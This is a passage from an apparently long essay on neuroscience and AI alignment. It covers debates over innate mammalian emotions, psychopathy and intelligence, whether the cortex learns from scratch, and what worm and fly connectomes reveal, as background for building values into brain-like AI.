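Songbirds also show how much such a drive leaves to upbringing. A male zebra finch raised by Bengalese finches will learn to sing like a Bengalese finch, because he inherits the drive to copy but learns the song from the birds that raise him. If an AI had a similar drive to adopt the norms of the people around it, its norms would depend just as heavily on who those people were.

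### Whether mammals share a set of emotions

In an earlier paper, *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay suggested that human values combine values common to mammals with human cognition and thousands of years of culture. An AI system could then use the mammalian values as its first guess about what people want. This requires mammals to share a definite set of emotional systems, and psychologists disagree about whether they do.

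Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist who studied laughter in rats, argued that they do. He listed seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. His main evidence came from electrical stimulation beneath the cortex, which produces recognisable behaviour such as attack or flight in many species. Animals also work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Panksepp took this as a sign that the stimulation produces feelings as well as movements.

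Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that the brain constructs emotions by using learned concepts to interpret bodily sensations. On her view, what is innate is closer to a general sense of feeling good or bad, calm or worked up. If fear were a single inherited programme, it should have a consistent bodily signature. A 2018 meta-analysis led by Erika Siegel, in Barrett's group, combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar measures, and did not find a distinct pattern for each emotion. Barrett also objects that brain stimulation produces actions, which don't correspond one-to-one with emotions. A frightened rat may freeze, run or attack, depending on the situation.

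The mouse experiments support part of each position. Some cells respond to isolation but not to hunger or restraint, so their response is more specific than a general sense of feeling bad. This counts in favour of inherited social systems. But a supporter of Barrett could accept every result and say that the cells regulate contact, while "loneliness" is a human concept that covers many different states. The experiments can't show whether a mouse feels lonely, so they do little to settle the dispute about feelings.

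Byrnes takes a position between Panksepp and Barrett: he believes in many innate circuits but doesn't expect them to correspond one to one with English words for emotions. This view is probably the most useful one for designing a reward function, because a training signal needs a trigger and an effect, whatever it is called. The proposal to start from mammalian values depends more on who is right. If Panksepp is right, the starting guess could be a list of specific needs, including care and play. If Barrett is right, it would contain little beyond comfort and bodily regulation, and the AI would have to learn from human culture nearly everything that distinguishes grief from guilt.

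### Intelligence without the usual social motives

Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives. As evidence, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, autistic people and a patient known as S.M., among others. He says they all have general intelligence, but their social instincts differ greatly from the average and from one another.

Psychopathy is the most relevant example. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which gives a score of 0 to 2 for each of 20 traits and behaviours, including lack of remorse, shallow emotion and a history of offending. Scores on such measures have little relation to intelligence, and high scorers' knowledge of right and wrong seems largely intact. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to judge which acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well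 the prisoners did, although some components of the score were linked to slightly worse performance.

These results support the claim that a person can be intelligent and understand morality while caring little about others. They don't show that intelligence can develop without social drives. Psychopaths often want status, admiration or control, and Byrnes says the sociopaths he has known were more interested in manipulating people than toys. Psychopaths also learned to speak as children, among people who talked to them. Byrnes thinks an AGI may need an innate tendency to attend to human speech and activity early in training, so even on his account intelligence could require some social drives, though not necessarily kindness.

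Autism is a poor example of missing social motivation. In 2012, Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out an influential theory that autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early childhood. But Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar argued in 2019 that researchers had misread behaviour such as avoiding eye contact as a lack of interest. Many autistic people say they avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable or makes it harder to listen, and many report wanting friends and feeling lonely.

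Byrnes makes a narrower claim in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he qualifies with "if I understand correctly". He suggests that many autistic people have fairly typical compassion but a weak drive to be liked, because they find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid the moments when that drive would develop. Masking, in which autistic people hide their traits to fit in, is common and is some evidence against this, though people may also mask to escape bullying or keep a job. Autism also varies too much for one missing or weakened drive to describe it.

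S.M. is a woman of normal intelligence whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides by a rare genetic disease. Byrnes describes her as more or less lacking negative social emotions, but the research mostly documents a narrower deficit, a striking lack of fear. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues exposed her to snakes and spiders and took her through a haunted house, and she showed curiosity and excitement but no fear. She still seems to have social motives. In an experiment by Daniel Kennedy and colleagues, she preferred to stand about 34 centimetres from another person, roughly half the average distance for the comparison group.

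Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem, so her case also concerns the wrong part of the brain for his purpose. But it fits his wider theory rather well. In 2013, Feinstein's group had S.M. and two other patients with similar damage breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. The innate alarm still worked when the trigger came from inside the body. S.M. seems to have lost the link from the sight of a snake to the alarm, the kind of link a Thought Assessor would provide.

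### Whether the argument needs brain scans

Brain imaging of psychopathy is much less consistent than summaries of it suggest. In 2020, Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs combined the results of functional imaging studies and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in a region that included the amygdala, and less in part of the anterior cingulate. This conflicts with the popular account that psychopaths have an underactive amygdala. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues reported in 2021 that nearly two thirds of the effects in the original studies of brain structure were null, but that null results made up only about a tenth of the effects cited in reviews.

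The argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness would be just as strong if every brain scan of a psychopath turned out to be normal. It relies on examples of people who reason well and can say what is right but show little concern for others, and interviews, tests and records of behaviour are enough to identify them.

Designers who wanted to build concern for others into an AI would need to know more about why people with psychopathy have so little of it. The cause could be a weak innate drive, learned predictors that never attached to other people's distress, or a habit of not paying attention to that distress. Harma Meffert and colleagues found some support for the last possibility in 2013. They showed films of hands touching or hurting each other to 18 offenders with psychopathy, whose brains responded less than those of a comparison group. When the researchers asked everyone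 to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. If the brain responses reflect empathy, which is a reverse inference, these offenders could empathize but seldom did.

Ordinary scans are unlikely to show whether an innate drive is weak. In mice, the cells that drive the animal to seek company and the cells that satisfy that drive lie in the same small nucleus of the hypothalamus. If human brains have the same arrangement, an ordinary scan would blur the two groups together.

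## Whether the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes proposed his Thought Assessors because he thinks the cortex starts life with no concepts that an innate drive could attach to. If evolution had instead put a concept of "friend" at a fixed place in the cortex, a few inherited connections from there to the hypothalamus could make friends rewarding without the brain having to learn the link.

### What the claim allows and denies

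In his series post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes refines his definition to say that the outputs of a part that learns from scratch initially help the animal no more often than chance. He compares such a part to an artificial neural network with random initial weights, or to an empty flash drive.

Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch differs from the idea of a blank slate. He accepts that genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age. The cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still fit his definition. He also accepts innate behaviour, provided that the brainstem or hypothalamus produces it. But he denies that the cortex has innate content, such as a circuit that can recognise a snake before it has learned anything.

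The definition is awkward because learning can begin in the womb. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth, and Byrnes suggests that they may serve as practice data for the visual system. One commenter on the post asked when the cortex counts as "initialized", offering options that ranged from the formation of its first synapses to college graduation. If genes produce the waves and the waves shape the visual cortex, then genes install some of the cortex's content through learning.

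### From unknown neurons to unknown weights

The claim matters for alignment because the goals people would want to give an AI, such as acting ethically or curing Alzheimer's disease, involve abstract concepts. Byrnes argues that in a system that learns from scratch, these concepts end up somewhere in a huge unlabelled structure that no programmer wrote. They may not exist early in training, so programmers can't write code in advance that refers to them. The genome has the same difficulty with learned concepts such as debt or popularity, which is why evolution couldn't simply give people a desire for many descendants.

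Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave the argument a more general form in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). An AI will probably learn what trees are, but designers who want it to value trees can't know before training where in the network the concept will be or how the network will encode it. Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with death, family, status and being cheated. Genes can specify a detector for simple sights, perhaps including a cute face, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place, but they can't specify a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death.

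Turner considered whether concepts form in similar places in every brain, so that an inherited circuit could detect the concept "person" at a fixed location. The objection was that people born blind develop very different functional areas. The circuit would be connected to the wrong place in their brains, yet they still come to care about others. Turner first put the chance that the genome can access several such mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion with another researcher, and finally lowered it to 3%.

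### Similar tissue and a small genome

One reason to think that the cortex learns from scratch is that it looks much the same everywhere. Areas for vision, hearing and language have broadly similar layers and cell types, and Byrnes points out that three-layered and six-layered cortex shade into each other. A single algorithm could learn vision in one place and language in another if it received different inputs, just as one design of artificial network can learn text, images or music. Byrnes says he can't see how a uniform cortex could work any other way.

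Two cortical areas could also run the same algorithm but start with different connection strengths, which are much harder to see under a microscope than layers and cell types. Some researchers hold a view like this and describe evolution as a kind of pretraining. The commenter who asked about initialisation also asked why evolution would not have given the visual cortex a head start on detecting edges, which have been part of visual input for as long as eyes have existed.

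Byrnes's best answer is based on random wiring. In several parts of the brain, large numbers of tiny granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. If chance determines which signals reach which cell, genes can't set up later circuits to interpret a particular cell's activity, so those circuits have to learn what it means. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of their equivalent cells. The argument is good for flies and plausible for the cerebellum, but weaker for the cortex, where, as the commenter replied, connections from the input layer to the layers above are far from random. Neurons in the visual cortex also respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, even in animals whose eyes have never been open. The retinal waves might have trained this response, but in that case it makes little difference whether anyone calls it learned or innate.

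A second general argument is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of Turner's wider theory, compares about 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion synapses. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and since each pair is one of four possibilities, it holds two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or a little under 0.8 gigabytes

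The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and it takes about 36 bits to pick out one of them. A list that gave the target of every synapse would therefore need

100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits

which is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit per synapse, enough to say only "strong" or "weak", would need 16,000 times the capacity. The cerebellum alone has some 50 billion granule cells, so if the whole genome did nothing but wire them up, it would have about an eighth of a bit for each.

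This calculation rules out an arbitrary list of connections, but a short rule can specify a regular pattern. A square grid of a million neurons, each connected to its nearest neighbours, has about two million connections. Listing their targets would take about 40 million bits, but the rule "connect to your nearest neighbours" takes only a few words. Such rules can also produce a whole body. Another commenter noted that the genome reliably turns one cell into an elephant with something like a quadrillion cells, without containing a list of those cells.

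Innate content also doesn't have to be large. A crude black-and-white picture of a face, 100 dots by 100, takes 10,000 bits, so 1% of the genome could hold about 6,000 of them. The harder problem is turning that information into connections between the right cells, because the chemical signals that guide growing fibres mostly mark out regions and cell types, not individual neurons. The small genome is therefore good evidence that most of the detailed wiring comes from chance and experience, but it is little help in determining whether the cortex has a modest stock of innate templates.

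### Rewired ferrets and missing senses

Experiments that change the cortex's input test this more directly. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, re-examine the best-known ones. In one, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on one-day-old ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. It had patches of neurons that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and its internal connections had come to resemble those of visual cortex.

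In a follow-up study, researchers rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still responded correctly to lights on the affected side after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting those lights but could still detect sounds.

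Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired cortex supported visual behaviour, but they doubt that it took on a new function. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the map of edge angles. Auditory and visual cortex also have much the same basic circuit, so both may carry out similar operations on whatever input they receive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. This reading is at least partly compatible with Byrnes's view, because a general operation that works on sound or light is close to what he means by cortical uniformity.

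They mainly dispute the idea that one area can take over the job of another. In their view, this counts as reorganisation only if the area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and affects behaviour by doing so. They argue that no known case, even in infancy, meets all three conditions, and that deprivation and injury only strengthen connections and abilities that were already there.

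People born blind are the most famous supposed case of cortex taking on a new function. Their primary visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one study magnetic stimulation over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Stimulating the brain's touch area for the reading hand disrupted reading less, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. Later work found that stimulation over the back of the head also made it harder for blind people to process word meanings, and the effects of stimulation spread beyond the target, so it is unclear what the visual cortex was contributing.

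The evidence is clearer for higher visual areas, and it shows that they keep similar functions without sight. An area that responds when sighted people see bodies also responds when blind people feel a model of a hand. Another part of the visual cortex sorts objects into categories in much the same way whether sighted people see them or blind people hear them. Some children born with dense cataracts, who had them removed as late as age 12, could make out some things immediately and were susceptible to a standard visual illusion. They may have had a little vision before surgery, but if other senses had taken over their visual cortex, they should have done much worse.

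Experiments on deaf cats add causal evidence, because researchers temporarily silenced small areas of cortex by cooling them. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling an area that normally locates sounds almost abolished the ability to locate visual targets on the side opposite the cooled area. The same cooling did not affect this ability in hearing cats. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect it in the deaf cats, while cooling a visual area abolished it in both groups. In the deaf cats, the sound-locating area had kept its role in locating things but used vision instead of hearing.

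Monkeys that have never seen a face provide evidence for learning. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three macaques whose human carers always wore welding masks. Brain scans found none of the face-selective patches that macaques normally have, although patches for hands and other categories were present. The monkeys also looked more at hands than at faces. That behaviour conflicts with Yoichi Sugita's 2008 finding that monkeys kept from seeing faces for six months or more preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects as soon as they saw both. The missing patches are still good evidence that a face area needs experience of faces, though three animals is a small sample. That experience may not have to be visual, since N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found in 2020 that the usual face area responds when people born blind feel a face with their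 hands.

Together, these studies are strong evidence against the idea that parts of the cortex are interchangeable. They are much weaker evidence against learning from scratch, because Byrnes's account allows genes to determine how each area connects to the rest of the brain. An area with connections suited to locating things will learn to locate them using whichever sense provides its input.

### Maps that outlast a hand

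*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the adult cortex reorganises. Older studies of monkeys and people had suggested that when an arm is lost, the face takes over the arm's area in the brain's map of the body. Nearly all the human evidence came from comparing amputees with other people, so nobody knew what the amputees' maps had looked like before amputation.

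Schone and colleagues scanned three adults before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards, up to five years later in one case. They also scanned 16 people who kept both arms. The participants moved their fingers, lips and toes, and after the amputation the three adults tried to move their missing fingers, which they could all still feel. The brain activity for the missing hand closely resembled the activity for the real hand before the amputation. A classifier trained on the earlier scans could identify which missing finger a participant was trying to move, with about 90% accuracy for two participants and 67% for the third, well above chance for all three. The lip area did not expand into the hand area. The lip area also looked similar in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

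Although this study followed only three people, it is much better evidence than the older comparisons because it followed the same people over time. But it tests whether adult maps change, and a map that the cortex learned in childhood and then kept would be about as likely to produce this result as an inherited one. The result therefore does little to show where the maps came from. Schone and colleagues also mention that other researchers have observed some remapping in children. Makin and Krakauer's claim that the layout of the body map is largely settled by birth is more relevant, although a fetus moves and touches itself, so it has some data to learn from.

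### Categories in the first months of life

Studies of infants get closer to the time when cortical content first appears, and they have improved quickly. It is difficult to keep a baby awake and still in a scanner. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017) tested 17 babies aged three to eight months and obtained usable scans from nine. Eight of those nine had regions that responded preferentially to faces or scenes. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) combined two datasets covering 65 infants, the youngest 2.6 months old, and reported face-selective responses.

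The largest study is *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers showed infants pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts, and obtained usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. At two months, activity on the underside of the visual cortex was already more similar for two pictures from the same category than for pictures from different ones, even after the researchers controlled for size, colour and shape. The activity also differed between animate and inanimate things, and its correlation with a simple animate-inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A region on the side of the visual cortex that distinguishes objects well in adults showed no such organisation at two or nine months.

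O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants' brain activity with an artificial network's responses to the same pictures. The network matched the infants better after training on images than with random weights. This shows that a system can acquire such categories by learning from images, but not that the infants did. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants' categories come from two months of learning or from an inherited mechanism.

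Kamps, Chen and colleagues tried to narrow down which experiences matter in *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026). They showed videos to 32 infants aged two to nine months. The three regions that respond to scenes in adults also responded more in the infants to scenes than to faces, objects and other comparison videos. This was true even of the 22 infants who could not yet crawl, so these regions develop without infants having to find their own way around.

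The brain's response to scenes might still develop just from seeing the world move past. Kamps and colleagues sent text messages to the parents of 222 infants at random times to ask whether the baby was being moved around. They estimated from the replies that the younger half of their scanned infants, who were under four months old on average, had spent about 286 waking hours in motion, about half of them facing forward. The response to scenes did not reliably increase with age, which counts slightly against slow learning, but scans of single infants are noisy. Artificial networks have learned a lot from 200 hours of video from a child's head camera, although that child was older and could see better.

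*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024) found categories appearing later than the fMRI studies did. It used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, on four groups of 14 to 17 infants and found face responses only after four months of age. EEG could miss small patches that fMRI can pick out. Still, the disagreement makes the age at which these categories appear less certain than the fMRI studies alone suggest.

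People who believe in innate content would expect early categories. These categories are only mildly surprising if the cortex learns from scratch, because by Byrnes's count a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds to learn from. His definition of learning from scratch also concerns useful outputs, and infants' behaviour shows no sign of the animate-inanimate distinction until about ten months. The cortex may therefore group pictures long before the infant can use the groupings.

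### Animals that are born able

Newborns are a better test because they have had almost no visual experience. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded EEG from babies one to four days old and found that upright face-like patterns produced stronger responses than inverted ones, apparently in the cortex as well. This is some of the best evidence against the strong form of the claim, though signals from an innate detector deeper in the brain could also have driven the cortical response.

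The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the broadest case for innate ability in 2019, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt can stand within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, he proposed that it contains compressed wiring rules, and he called this limit the "genomic bottleneck". On his account, animals are born with highly structured brains, which lets them learn quickly.

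Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single thing. A colt's first steps are evidence against the cortex learning from scratch only if the cortex controls them, and the brainstem and spinal cord are more likely to control them. Byrnes also cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who concluded that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains that control gradually over the first year and beyond. They say that many infant studies wrongly attribute the brainstem's functions to the cortex.

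This is a fair reply to Zador's examples, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because the brainstem may be responsible for a newborn's abilities, and where the cortex is clearly responsible, it may have learned in the womb. Byrnes says he is confident mainly because the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable basis for a research programme, but it gives outsiders little to check.

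### The version that alignment needs

The evidence best supports a moderate version of the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Genes set up areas whose connections largely determine what kind of job each will do, and they may give some areas a rough head start. Experience then supplies most of the detail. The evidence neither refutes nor establishes Byrnes's stronger claim that the cortex is useless until it has learned something.

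The alignment argument requires only that people learn concepts such as "friend" and "honesty", and that genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, not that the cortex learns from scratch. An innate preference for edges at certain angles, or even for faces, is compatible with both premises. Turner calls learning from scratch "a nice and clean sufficient condition" and notes that values could be inaccessible to the genome without it.

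This evidence seems to weaken one part of Turner's case. Turner rejected fixed locations on the grounds that blind people's brains have very different functional areas. The studies that Makin and Krakauer review suggest that higher visual areas keep much the same roles in blind people, so an inherited connection from "the area for bodies" to a reward circuit is more feasible than Turner allowed. But an area contains a great many neurons, so such a connection might distinguish a body from a tree but is unlikely to distinguish a friend from a rival. There is also no comparable evidence that honesty has a fixed location at all.

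Several commenters on Turner's essay argued that evolution used proxies to get around the problem. A newly hatched chick has a simple innate detector for large moving things nearby. During a short period after hatching, the chick's mother is usually what sets it off, so the chick learns to recognise and follow her. Turner replied that this detector responds to a simple visual cue, which the genome could always access. Another commenter proposed that evolution relied on bodily signals such as hunger and fear, which older circuits already controlled and which the newer parts of the brain learn to predict. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Both suggestions resemble Byrnes's solution, in which innate signals train a link to whatever the animal has learned.

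The comparison with AI is also inexact. Before training, a designer is in much the same position as the genome. After training, the designer can do things that evolution could not, such as stopping the system, copying it, showing it thousands of examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and searching for activity that distinguishes the two. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough for a brain-like AI. Such an AI might have millions of learned concepts to examine, and these would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to check them might lose to a competitor that didn't.

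Designers could also copy evolution and use a proxy early in training. The method fails when the early environment is unusual. Chicks, for example, will also imprint on a human or a glider. Anyone who used this method to make an AI care about people would have to control what the AI encountered while the attachment was forming.

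## From wiring diagrams and circuit models to AI design

If human drives come from innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers might learn how those drives work by mapping the circuits neuron by neuron. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have made connectomes of a worm and a fruit fly, and some people who work on AI safety want one of a mouse and eventually of a human. Its value to an AI designer would depend on how much researchers can learn about an animal from its wiring.

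### Forty years with a map of the worm

The usual form of the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which are nearly the same in every animal. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, traced through electron microscope images of very thin slices. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the map had a major gap in the cord of neurons along the worm's belly, and early attempts to complete it relied on unjustified guesses about which neurons resembled each other. Researchers have since mapped more worms, but they still can't predict from the wiring what a worm will do.

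A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a neuron's effect. It shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong or fast each connection is, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. In the worm C. elegans, for example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, yet it excites AIY by releasing another. Connections also change with experience and with the animal's state. Neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor.

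Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured signals between neurons in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) met their strict standard for a response. In many directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron consistently produced no response in the other.

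They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, with the signs of the connections estimated from gene activity. To compare the simulation with the real worms, they used

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring model scored below 0, although the pairs it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the others. Even with the best-fitting strength and sign for every known connection, the fit was still poor, which suggested that some signals travelled outside the wiring.

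Randi and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally. The mutants' responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID set off strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to, and in the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. The group found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides.

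The engineered worms were less healthy than ordinary ones and crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signals may differ too. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and is the best evidence that even a perfect wiring diagram would be incomplete. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signals in larger brains, where they have farther to drift.

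Modellers now test their models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares simulated responses with the measured ones for a core group of neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still leaves out signals that travel outside the wiring.

### Predictions from the fly's wiring

Models of the fruit fly have done better. In 2024, a large collaboration published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned it into a simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the voltage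 leaks back towards rest over about 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took nearly all the settings from earlier work and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

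For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That slightly overstates its predictive power, because always predicting "no extension" would have scored 87%. The likelihood ratio is a better measure. The model predicted extension for 10 of the 14 types that caused it (71%) and for 1 of the 92 that did not (1.1%), a ratio of about 66. Few results in human brain imaging have a ratio close to this. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

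Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, which would have been hard to guess from the synapse counts alone.

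Simulated neurons are silent until something drives them, so the model can't show the effect of inhibiting a normally active neuron. This probably explains why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding by silencing a cell that suppresses feeding. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added information about the task the circuit performs. They built a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system. Using this wiring reduced the number of unknown settings from well over a million to 734. They set these by training the network to estimate movement in video clips, without any recordings from flies. They trained 50 copies from different starting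 points and studied the ten that did the task best.

Taken together, the ten models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or dark, and they identified the fly's known motion detectors. Training contributed little to the light and dark predictions, since copies with the right wiring and random settings also did well on them. But those copies were poor at predicting which cells respond to motion, and in which direction. Copies trained on the task with only a coarse version of the wiring also did badly. Predicting motion responses therefore required both the detailed wiring map and a correct idea of what the circuit was for. Researchers know what a motion detector is for, but they are much less sure what a circuit behind guilt or friendship would be for.

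The fly also provides some evidence about the learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of the fly's internal states and some outside cues. Each kind signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. He takes this as a hint that brains have trained many separate predictors since early in evolution. The anatomy is good evidence that a brain can have many training signals, and tracing the inputs to each kind of neuron could show what the fly's reward function responds to. It's weaker evidence about people, because our last common ancestor with flies lived more than 500 million years ago.

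### Larger maps and a virtual fly

In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain. According to the Allen Institute, the team spent seven years on the work, locating half a billion synapses and tracing about four kilometres of nerve fibre. The team also recorded the neurons' activity, so researchers can compare wiring and function in the same tissue.

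A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. The total is about $100–300 per neuron, nearly all of it for human labour that better AI could replace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion.

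Wiring diagrams are improving faster than recordings of brain activity. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* therefore recommends starting with animals with fewer than a million neurons, because researchers can already record from their whole brains and find out which biological details a faithful model needs.

Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Another fly map, which Nature published in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, this map challenges the idea that behaviour has a central controller.

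In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, move the legs. A few neurons in the brain model steer these controllers, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects them. The virtual fly's visual system hardly influences what it does. Eon Systems states that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

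### A microprocessor under the electrodes

Even a perfect simulation of the brain might leave researchers unable to explain how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on the chip that ran early Atari games. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits, in enough detail to simulate every one. Because engineers know exactly how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal it. The "behaviours" they studied were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

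They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest affected only some of the games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs carries out a simple operation, such as a step in adding numbers, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that it is specialized for that game.

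Recording from single transistors was just as misleading. Some switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity over regions, somewhat as fMRI does, revealed brain-like rhythms that were only by-products of the computation. A method for detecting which regions influence each other found some real links and missed others. Analysing all the transistors together identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but didn't show how the chip processes information.

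Brains differ from chips in many ways, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Starting up a game also uses many functions at once, and they suggest lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. Their criticism applies most strongly to researchers who collect large amounts of data and hope a pattern will explain it. It applies less to the experiments on lonely mice, which tested a specific idea about one drive and checked that hunger and restraint didn't activate the same cells. The chip study also supports mapping in one respect, because nobody could have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram.

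### Lobsters with the same rhythm

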